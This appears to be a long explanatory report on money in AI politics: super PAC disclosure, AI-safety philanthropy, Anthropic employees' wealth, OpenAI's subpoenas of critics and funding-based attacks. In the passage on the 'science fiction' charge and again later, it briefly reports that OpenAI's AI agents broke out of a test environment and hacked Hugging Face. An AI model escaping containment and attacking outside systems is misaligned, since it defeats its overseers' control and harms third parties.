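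Campaign Legal Center's *“Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* describes groups that form just before an election and time their activity so that donors' names come out too late. Building the Future fits this pattern, whether or not its founders chose the date for that reason. Established committees also benefit from the reporting schedule. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), dated December 3, shows that the committee took in $9.9 million and spent $170.7 million from October 15 to November 23.

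### Paid influencers and unknown vendors

Knowing who the donors are doesn't always reveal what their money bought. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting, says Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules, and the super PACs deny wrongdoing. If a committee pays a new company that then hires an advertising agency, the public may see only the company's name.

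Payments to influencers are even harder to trace. The Federal Trade Commission's rules against hidden endorsements cover products and services. The FEC requires notices on many online political ads, but has no rule that clearly requires a paid creator to label a post. If a super PAC pays an agency to recruit creators, its report usually lists the agency but not the creators. A message about China's progress in AI that names no candidate isn't election advertising. The parenting influencers who labeled their Build American AI videos as ads probably disclosed more than federal law required.

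### Stricter rules in California and Europe

California requires more disclosure than federal law. Ads from a committee formed for a ballot measure must name its three largest contributors of $50,000 or more. A sponsored committee must also include its sponsor in its name, which is why OpenAI appeared in the name of its child safety coalition. Since 2024, people whom a committee pays to post about a candidate or measure have also had to say they were paid.

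California also traces election money through nonprofits. A nonprofit that spends enough on state campaigns must attribute that spending to its donors, starting with the most recent. If donor A gives a nonprofit $2 million in January, donor B gives $3 million in March, and the nonprofit passes $4 million to a campaign committee in April, it would report $3 million from B and $1 million from A. It can leave out donors who barred political use of their money.

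If Congress had applied this rule to federal races, Public First Action would have had to name the donors behind its $24.3 million. Anthropic would not have been named, because it had restricted its gifts. The rule would not have covered Build American AI's ads and sign-up campaigns as long as they did not involve elections.

The European Union's Transparency Register covers lobbying, so it would cover such groups. Organizations must register before certain activities, such as meeting senior EU officials. A noncommercial group must publish its budget and name any donor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget. Public First Action, with perhaps $100 million, would have to name donors of more than about $10 million, which would include Anthropic but not someone who gave $8 million. Build American AI, with $50 million, would have to name donors of more than $5 million. It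 would have to name three people who gave $13 million each, but not 13 people who gave $3 million each. A donor could also give through another nonprofit, and the register would show only that nonprofit.

### Should the law make groups name their donors?

In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the state could not force the NAACP to hand over its members' names. It did so because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, and people can't associate freely if joining a group puts them in danger.

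In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court let corporations spend without limit on independent election messages. But eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure rules for such spending, reasoning that voters can judge a message better when they know who is behind it. Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed with that part, pointing to people who had been harassed after donating to California's 2008 campaign against same-sex marriage.

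In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a California rule that required charities to give the state attorney general confidential lists of their major donors. The state had collected lists from tens of thousands of charities, seldom used them to begin investigations, and accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the lists online. Since *Bonta*, a disclosure rule has to serve an important public interest and be narrowly tailored to it.

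A law requiring disclosure of the donors behind Public First Action's super PAC money would be fairly easy to defend in court because it would concern election spending. It would be much easier to challenge a law that required Build American AI to name everyone who pays for its messages about China.

The best reason for disclosure may be that the people a donor wants to influence often already know about the gift. A donor to a nonprofit that keeps its donors anonymous can privately tell a candidate who paid for the ads. The candidate then has a reason to be grateful, but voters, who don't know about the gift, can't watch for favors in return.

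People who work in AI may have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee of Meta's superintelligence lab gave $50,000 under a publicly disclosed name to each of two super PACs in the Public First network, while Meta was funding opposing committees. A junior colleague might be afraid to do the same. Groups that criticize AI companies also have practical reasons to keep their donor lists private, since OpenAI has used subpoenas to seek information about critics' donors.

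Brockman's withdrawn $25 million supports the arguments both for and against disclosure. Publicity pressured him into abandoning a lawful gift, which is what opponents of disclosure warn about. But the pressure came from people who work for him and thought he was spending in their company's name. They seem to have used the information as supporters of disclosure hope people will. He was also much less vulnerable than a Black teacher in Alabama in 1956 whose employer might learn that she belonged to the NAACP.

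A law that named only donors who gave an advocacy group more than, say, $100,000 a year would keep ordinary supporters' names private and still identify the people with enough money to shape the group. Some large donors face threats too, but the *Citizens United* majority left room to exempt groups that can show their donors are likely to face reprisals.

### What the proposed reforms would have revealed

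Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers and key individuals to political groups tied to the industry. It wants transparency rules that make political money easier to trace, and better enforcement of the rule that outside spenders must act independently of candidates. Its largest proposal is to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending.

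How much the transparency rules would reveal depends on how lawmakers write them. A rule that traced super PAC money to its original source would have revealed the donors behind Public First Action's $24.3 million. It would have added little about Leading the Future, whose main donors are already public, and nothing about Build American AI unless it also covered issue ads. That would be awkward for the side that asks for more transparency. With faster reporting, New York voters would have learned of Amodei's gift before the June primary, and South Carolina voters would have learned who donated to Building the Future. Neither change would identify a sponsor who pays an influencer to talk about China.

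Federal law already forbids making a political contribution in someone else's name. In *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC's apparent straw donor scheme*, a complaint announced on November 30, 2026, the watchdog group CREW argues that an obscure nonprofit hid the real source of millions of dollars given to a super PAC. The same charge would be harder to prove against Public First Action because it runs its own public campaigns. Someone would have to show that particular donors gave it money for it to pass on.

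Stricter independence rules address coordination between campaigns and the outside groups that support them. Transformer reported that a watchdog group had raised concerns about possible illegal coordination between Bores's campaign and Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported him. Better enforcement could settle such questions but would not reveal hidden donors.

Limits on election spending would require a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal. Such limits could have stopped the Brockmans' $12.5 million gifts to Leading the Future, which were already public. But the couple could then have given the money to Build American AI without anyone outside the group knowing.

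## Safety philanthropy and the wealth of AI company staff

Coefficient Giving, the largest safety-focused foundation, publishes a list of its grants, so outsiders can see much more of how it spends its money than how Build American AI does. Its critics worry that too many of the experts who advise governments on AI depend on it and a few other donors.

### Fellows in Congress

Politico's 2023 report *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought this worry to a wide audience. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for technology fellows in Washington. It had also effectively created the nonprofit that employed them, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress and federal agencies. Three senators who led work on AI legislation for the majority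 leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing them. But in a document last updated in August 2022, the foundation said that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued "ideological diversity".

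Politico's evidence is about access, which can matter even if no fellow takes instructions. A senator with one adviser on AI will hear most about the subjects that adviser knows. Zwetsloot's best defense was that congressional offices have so few technical staff that company lobbyists can overpower them. A senator is probably better off with a Horizon fellow than with no one, as long as she and her constituents know who pays the fellow.

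The fellows were there as experts, like most of the other people the foundation was paying for, and did not claim to speak for the public.

### How one funder can look like many voices

Open Philanthropy also funded research that fellows could cite. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got almost all its money from the foundation. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, went on to run RAND, a large think tank. In the spring of 2023, the foundation gave RAND $15.5 million to spend at his discretion, with $10 million of it for biosecurity. That September, RAND's Jeff Alstott and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified to the same Senate panel about long-term AI risks. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul".

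RAND and CSET both say that donors do not influence their conclusions, and they may well be right. But a senator should give their agreement less weight if the same foundation chose to fund both because of their interest in the subject.

The effect can build up. Suppose one foundation supports an institute that publishes a paper on AI and engineered viruses, a fellow who hands it to a senator, a reporter who writes about it, and a second institute that cites the news story as a sign of growing concern. Even if the paper is correct, the senator may think she has seen four separate signs of concern when they all come from that paper.

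Safety donors fund reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of fellows who cover AI inside newsrooms for up to two years. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, lists NBC News, Bloomberg, The Guardian and The Verge among the hosts and treats the program as a way to buy frightening coverage. Supporting that claim would require comparing the fellows' articles with those of their colleagues. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

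The academic critics Politico quoted were more worried about what Congress would ignore. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, said that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University called the focus "speculative science fiction" and doubted that Congress would return to AI after passing one law. RAND answered that analysts can study catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time.

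The "science fiction" charge has become less credible since July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Raji's worry about attention is harder to dismiss, because a donor who is right about a danger can still draw attention away from other people's problems.

### What the $2.879 billion counts

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of AI safety groups, has tried to total the funding for the whole field. Techdirt's *2023* put effective altruism's contribution since 2014 at half a billion dollars. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported a newer Weiss-Blatt figure of more than $1 billion, along with a map of hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs. Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map totals $2.879 billion and attributes roughly 71% of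 it, or about $2.04 billion, to Coefficient Giving.

That total includes projected commitments as well as past grants, so not all of it has been spent. Donors do not always keep their commitments. The Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, promised money to many safety nonprofits before his exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Some of the nonprofits had planned around grants that never came, and others faced demands to return money they had already received.

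Adding up grants can also count the same dollar twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a safety research institute, names Coefficient Giving and CSET among its principal supporters. The same foundation was CSET's largest donor, at least in 2023. If Coefficient gives CSET $10 million and CSET passes $2 million of it to FAR.AI, the grants add up to $12 million, though only $10 million entered the field. FAR.AI also appears to have one more independent funder than it does.

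The 71% share depends on the same choices. If $800 million of Coefficient's $2.04 billion were still to come and everyone else had paid in full, the foundation would have provided about 60% of the money so far. It would still be by far the largest funder. In October 2025 it published a post acknowledging that it held "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asking other donors to correct its blind spots.

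The foundation's own figures make the map's total of $2.04 billion plausible but do not confirm it. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts the foundation's lifetime giving to all causes at $7 billion, of which $2.04 billion would be 29%. The foundation also spends heavily on global health and farm animals. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, about half of the $2 billion it expects to give in 2026 will go to health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

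The table lists individual grants, which show more about what the money is for. It combines entries from Open Philanthropy's grant list with grants that Politico and TNW reported.

| Recipient | Grants | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $97 million | Researches technology policy |
| Redwood Research | $36.6 million | Studies how to control AI systems |
| OpenAI | $30 million | Develops AI; the 2017 grant was for safety work |
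| RAND | $15.5 million | Researches public policy |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Does research and advocacy on AI risk |
| Epoch AI | $4.1 million | Tracks AI's progress |
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million | Places fellows in government and think tanks |
| University of California, Berkeley | $0.9 million | Does academic research and training |

These grants come to about $192 million. Reporters tend to pick large or surprising grants, so this is not a random sample, but it does show that "AI safety funding" should not be used to mean campaign money. One of the biggest grants went to the company whose president now funds the other side. None of the recipients is a membership organization.

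Some critics use much larger numbers. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. The report says that a network of donors around Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion "publicly pledged". In early 2026, Transformer estimated that Anthropic's founders had promised the same amount, $37.8 billion, to charity. The founders can give that money to any cause, including malaria nets, so it is wrong to treat the whole sum as a fund for warning people about AI.

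### Anthropic's new fortunes

In January 2026 Anthropic's seven founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Each was then worth about $3.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the pledge was worth $112 billion at that valuation, which implies that the founders' shares were worth $140 billion, or an average of $20 billion per founder.

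Anthropic's staff of about 5,300 hold a combined stake of $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). The average is $44 million each, though early employees surely hold much more than recent ones. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, into its own public benefit fund.

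Very little of this money has reached charities yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable, and its value depends on the share price, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

Most of the money may never go to AI policy. Many of these donors know effective altruism well, and the charities popular among effective altruists include several that prevent malaria. But a small fraction of the money would be enough to change the safety field. If the founders gave away a tenth of the $112 billion each year, and 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year. In a little over five years, that would equal the total on Weiss-Blatt's map.

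Some of Anthropic employees' wealth could go to groups that check the company's work. Anthropic's revised safety policy, published in February 2026, recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do such reviews. (Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.) A reviewer could own no Anthropic shares, as the policy requires, and still get most of its income from Anthropic shareholders.

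Transformer expects donors to favor groups that evaluate models, do technical research or write rules that companies can accept. It thinks PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which want to stop development of the most advanced AI, are unlikely to receive much. No one would have to plan this selection effect. Thousands of employees who believe their company is doing good would each give to groups that seem sensible to them, and few would choose a group that wants the company to stop.

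Safety groups have adopted very different rules about such gifts.

| Group | What it does | Its rule on money from AI companies and their people |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Refuses companies, their executives and people it works with on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center | Funds journalism about AI | Refuses companies that develop the most advanced AI, and their employees |
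| Humans in Control | Organizes volunteers | Accepts employees' gifts but refuses founders and top executives |
| Epoch AI | Tracks AI's progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI | Research and advocacy | Had no published policy on employees' gifts in March 2026 |

METR says that in practice it has been stricter than its rule and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. A group that refuses donations from the richest people who care about its work must find money elsewhere.

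A group that refuses company money but accepts gifts from employees still has to decide what to do with donations the company makes to match them. Anthropic matches employees' donations at up to three to one. If an engineer gives $10,000 and the company adds $30,000, the engineer has chosen the recipient, but three-quarters of the money is Anthropic's.

Donors can also give through a fund. Coefficient Giving now invites people who can give more than $250,000 a year to join funds for particular causes, including AI safety. A group that would refuse an Anthropic employee's check could receive the same money as a grant from the fund. To avoid this, it would have to ask the fund where the money came from.

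### Donors who sell nothing but own shares

The foundation's defenders say it has no product to protect, while Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman have large investments at stake. Its spokesman Mike Levine told Politico that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. He added it supports many groups that do not share its concerns about catastrophe. In 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and did not have the same personal stakes as the two rival companies.

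But the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic through its $124 million funding round in 2021. He promised to put any returns back into his philanthropy, which is a good answer to the charge that he funds safety work to get richer. He still has a conflict of interest, because his philanthropy will have more to give if Anthropic does well.

If an Anthropic founder with the average stake of $20 billion plans to give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion, a law that halved the company's value would cost her $2 billion and her charities $8 billion. She might sincerely believe that the $8 billion would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Her reason for opposing the law would then be unselfish, but her opposition would still favor the company.

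It is less clear which laws such a donor should want. Raji feared in 2023 that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help bring in licensing, which only firms like OpenAI and Anthropic could afford. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare small ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". People who worry about a donor's shares should therefore say which policy the shares would lead the donor to support, and check whether the grantees support it. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. If he still holds much stock in its parent, Meta, he would benefit from the light rules that Meta wants and many of his grantees oppose.

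AI companies' share prices also affect how much money there is to scrutinize them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers. TNW notes that Redwood depends on philanthropy, and argues that as AI fortunes replace older ones, the budget for checking AI companies will rise and fall with their share prices. If Anthropic's shares lost 80% of their value, the founders' $112 billion would fall to about $22 billion.

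Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, raises the same danger and suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds safety work, are also heavily exposed to AI. One commenter on a draft had asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, how likely such a crash was within two years. Claude answered 10%, and the commenter would have guessed higher. Another commenter suggested that the loss might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less in that world. That depends on why shares fell. There would be less to check if progress had stalled, but after a disaster investigators would need more money when it was running out.

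A foundation with no AI shares would have a better claim to independence than either coalition's main donors. Coefficient can't fully make that claim, and its claim will weaken if, as Smith expects, it becomes a main channel for Anthropic's wealth. It could help its case by publishing how much of each fund comes from people who hold shares in AI companies.

### Critics inside the movement

Some of Coefficient's harshest critics share its fears. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused it of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a grantmaker might also turn down a protest group because it doubts that protests work. Outsiders could begin to tell which explanation is right by checking how Coefficient treats other groups that want binding limits on Anthropic but use quieter methods.

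Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that "humanists" should take the lead. The same magazine has published Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, who warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy AIs. Berger describes part of his foundation's thinking as "utilitarian-ish", and the foundation has given the Center millions of dollars. So at least one grantee has been willing to attack ideas common among its funder's friends.

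Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford and a critic of effective altruism, trusts Anthropic's employees to keep most of their promises and would like them to spend the money on improving their own industry. But he thinks paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that donors will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable to someone. A fee on all large AI companies, paid into a fund they do not control, would be one way to make the industry accountable. Government institutes would be another, though Berger says they have had trouble keeping staff.

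### Experts first, the public later

Weiss-Blatt says the groups on her map are not "a grassroots movement. It's a top down one." This seems right for most of the field's history. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. The people they supported found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Paid videos for the general public came later.

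Berger's view of philanthropy fits this history. He told Smith that it suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but might never win a vote and have no obvious customers. Coefficient began funding AI safety when most people found the subject strange. There is nothing wrong with that, and funding early experts may have been the most useful way to spend the money. But a foundation that chose a cause partly because the public wasn't asking for it can't later use its grantees' numbers as evidence of what the public wants.

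Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, disputes the idea that billionaires created public distrust of AI. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires discuss. If he is right, safety groups also have a weaker claim to speak for people who fear AI, because most of those people fear different things than the groups do.

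Groups that try to organize the public say they have seen little of the money. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a roundup published in late November, calls them "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. It says extra money would help within weeks, and that groups short of money can become too cautious to act. Most of the groups wrote their own summaries, which no one had independently checked. Vael Gates, who helped assemble the roundup, founded one of the groups, Humans in Control. An appeal for funds is weak evidence of the size of the funding gap, but the claim matches the grants in the table above.

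PauseAI has been short of money too. A reader of its 2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, asked what it had told volunteers about having funds only until October, and noted that its local chapters mostly support themselves. The shortage is hard on the central staff, but the chapters have a kind of independence that RAND and CSET lack, because volunteers who pay their own expenses can't lose a grant for saying the wrong thing.

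Donors could easily change this balance. A few Anthropic employees could fund every group in the roundup with a small share of their wealth. The groups would have more staff and larger meetings, but their opponents could fairly ask whom the movement represented. To prepare for this, Humans in Control asks for small recurring gifts as well as large ones, and refuses money from founders and top executives. An employee with $44 million in shares could still become its largest donor under that rule.

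The group's plan also leaves some doubt about how much its volunteers decide. Gates started the group in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, has run it since August. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams, starting in states that vote early in presidential primaries. This is real organizing and requires much more of people than filling in a web form. But the group set its long-term goal, an international agreement not to build AI that people can't control, before most of the volunteers arrived.

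Humans in Control is unusually frank in saying that people may care about present harms without wanting to organize around the loss of control over AI. It lists as a risk to its plan that volunteers will push for policies that do not reduce the dangers it cares about, and it uses training and agreed messages to prevent this. A campaign needs some discipline, but a group that speaks for its volunteers would treat their disagreement as a reason to reconsider its position. Humans in Control could let its volunteers vote on its aims. It might then become a campaign about jobs and data centers, and its donors would have to decide whether to keep paying for it.

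## How each side uses funding to discredit the other

Opponents of AI regulation cite safety groups' small circle of donors as a reason to ignore the groups' warnings. Safety groups and their allies point to the industry money behind their opponents. Both sides are often right about who paid, but they claim much more than the payments show.

An accusation about funding gives listeners a reason to stop relying on the person who made a claim, but it doesn't refute the claim. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. A researcher she trusts would warn her 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were not, so his warning should raise her estimate to about 82%. Then she hears that his funder pays for warnings, and decides he would have warned her 90% of the time in either case. Her estimate should go back to 50% but no lower, because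 a paid warning isn't evidence that the model is safe, though accusers often talk as if it were.

An accusation about funding is easy to make because one grant, old job or shared board member is enough to raise suspicion. It is hard to answer because the accused may have to prove that a payment or conversation never happened. The accusation can still be fair. Campaign Legal Center makes it against AI donors on both sides and compares their spending to that of oil, drug and cryptocurrency companies. The Center's complaint is about who gets heard, so it doesn't have to show that any donor's argument is wrong.

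### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that public distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg reports that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research into AI safety groups and their donors, and on a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Sacks took the gap as a sign that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate.

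Weiss-Blatt's research supports the claim about donors, since a few people do fund much of the field, but the poll doesn't support the claim about public opinion. China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much safety donors spend there, including how free people are to criticize a technology that the government promotes. A better test would compare the United States with countries where these donors have spent little. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same two figures as Sacks, and puts Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%. Something other than American propaganda has to explain the Canadian and Dutch figures.

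Open Philanthropy replied that technology had greatly improved human life and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks. This answers the charge that it hates technology, but not the charge that its money changed public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better answer on the risks themselves, saying that wealthy people's belief in a danger "isn't an argument against it".

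### Does Anthropic want rules that hurt its rivals?

"Regulatory capture" is when an industry gains enough control over its own regulation to make the rules serve it instead of the public. *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Sacks has used the phrase against AI companies' calls for a government-coordinated slowdown. Critics most often accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, because it funds a campaign to regulate its own industry.

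Regulation can help a large company by hurting small ones more. If a reporting rule costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue loses 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $40 million loses 25%. Anthropic's proposed exemption for small developers would remove most of that advantage. Co-founder Jack Clark's opposition to licensing is also evidence against the charge that the company supports regulation to gain such an advantage.

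Even with such an exemption, a slowdown could favor the leading companies, because a developer that is behind can't catch up if the rules stop everyone from training stronger models. But by late September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI developer, had joined Dario Amodei in endorsing some means of "pacing" AI development. Anthropic's main rivals are unlikely to support a plot against themselves. A more plausible accusation is that a slowdown could protect all of these companies from newcomers.

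Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, which are meant to hold back Chinese developers, including some that compete with it. Anthropic can gain from the controls and also sincerely believe that they make the world safer. Outsiders who document the gain still have to guess why Anthropic supports them.

The same question applies to OpenAI. It wrote to Governor Newsom while California was negotiating SB 53, a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI was among the first to sign the European code. A newer rival without such agreements would have had to meet the state's full requirements. OpenAI said it wanted to harmonize the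 state's standards with others, and that may have been its real aim. But a critic of Anthropic who ignores the letter is asking the question about only one company.

Sacks has an interest too. He founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups and may gain from lighter rules, though that doesn't make him wrong about regulatory capture.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI went beyond public accusations and used a court case to ask its critics who paid them. Musk had sued the company over its plan to restructure its for-profit business. In April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims that accused him of making a "fake takeover bid" and asked the court to stop his attacks (OpenAI, 2025). The company then sent legal demands for documents, called subpoenas, to nonprofits that had criticized it. NBC News counted at least seven of these nonprofits, according to Landymore's *OpenAI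 Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

One of OpenAI's subpoenas went to Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53. A sheriff's deputy brought another to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Calvin waited to describe this publicly until Newsom had signed the bill, so that the dispute would not distract from the bill.

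OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held shares in its competitors. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said OpenAI subpoenaed Encode because the group had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. He also said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He thought it odd for a safety group to side with Musk and called subpoenas a routine step in litigation.

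His grounds for suspecting Encode's motives were weak. Many people who worry about AI safety had their own reason to oppose the restructuring, as Musk did. They thought it would reduce the nonprofit's control over the company. But OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing whether Musk had been secretly paying for campaigns against it, since that would have supported its counterclaims.

Some of OpenAI's evidence was very thin. It suspected that Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, was connected to another critical group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. A billionaire trying to hide his support would be unlikely to name the company after his best-known brand. The owners of the house, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that the street used to be called Tesla Street, according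 to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that if he had been asked about Musk's money, he would gladly have answered "man I wish". Kwon suggested that the Midas Project had formed suspiciously close to Musk's lawsuit. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, which would put its founding around March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first suit against OpenAI. Kwon was roughly right about the timing, but the timing doesn't show who funded the group.

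Kwon published OpenAI's requests to Encode to show that they were about Musk. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces all nine. Most concern Musk, Meta or the takeover bid, but one asked for every donor to Encode, with amounts and dates. Another asked for all of Encode's documents on OpenAI's governance, and a third for all its documents and communications about SB 53. OpenAI could have limited the SB 53 request to messages that involved Musk, as it did with some of the others. Kwon said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill.

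Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, disputed that this was routine. He pointed out that Encode was not a party to the case and that its brief already included information about its funding. By his account, at least three other recipients had filed no brief: the Midas Project, the campaign group Eko and the legal group LASST. All three had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and publicly criticized Musk. Page had worked with several of these groups, so he was not neutral, but anyone can check court records for who filed a brief.

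Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected, at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career." He wrote that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

No evidence of secret money from Musk or Meta has emerged. The subpoenas did little to test the suspicion, though, because Encode refused to hand over its documents and Kwon said most of the company's questions had gone unanswered. It is reasonable to infer from the breadth of the requests that they were meant to intimidate, but overzealous lawyers with little supervision could also have written them, as the journalist Timothy Lee suggested.

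Whatever the motive for the subpoenas, a group with three employees has to pay lawyers to answer one or persuade some to work for free. Johnston later reported that insurance brokers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news coverage of the dispute. His account is the only evidence of this, and he did not claim to know that OpenAI had intended it. If he is right, a suspicion about funding that no one ever found made it harder for a nonprofit to operate.

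### A resignation and the reaction to it

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and warned about AI's dangers. His posts drew 173 million views in under three weeks. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and many lawmakers called for regulation.

The administration and its allies responded by attacking effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. Some of the attacks had little to do with money or AI, as when critics pointed out that some effective altruists favor open borders.

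Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) used the same material against METR, which tests AI models. It objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact bears on whether METR's tests are sound, and METR refuses money from AI companies. The article also opposes a law requiring outside evaluators. A better objection would be that such a law would give METR more work and more influence, regardless of who funds it.

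Each side then investigated the other. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of the company were backing organizations that warn about AI, though "allies" is a loose word. Dustin Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic is a conflict of interest, but a shared backer doesn't show that the company tells the groups what to say.

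### Ten thousand posts

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, studied the attacks for Model Republic. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X through keyword searches and identified dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticizing METR. All nine had circulated before, and each became much more common right after Coxon's resignation.

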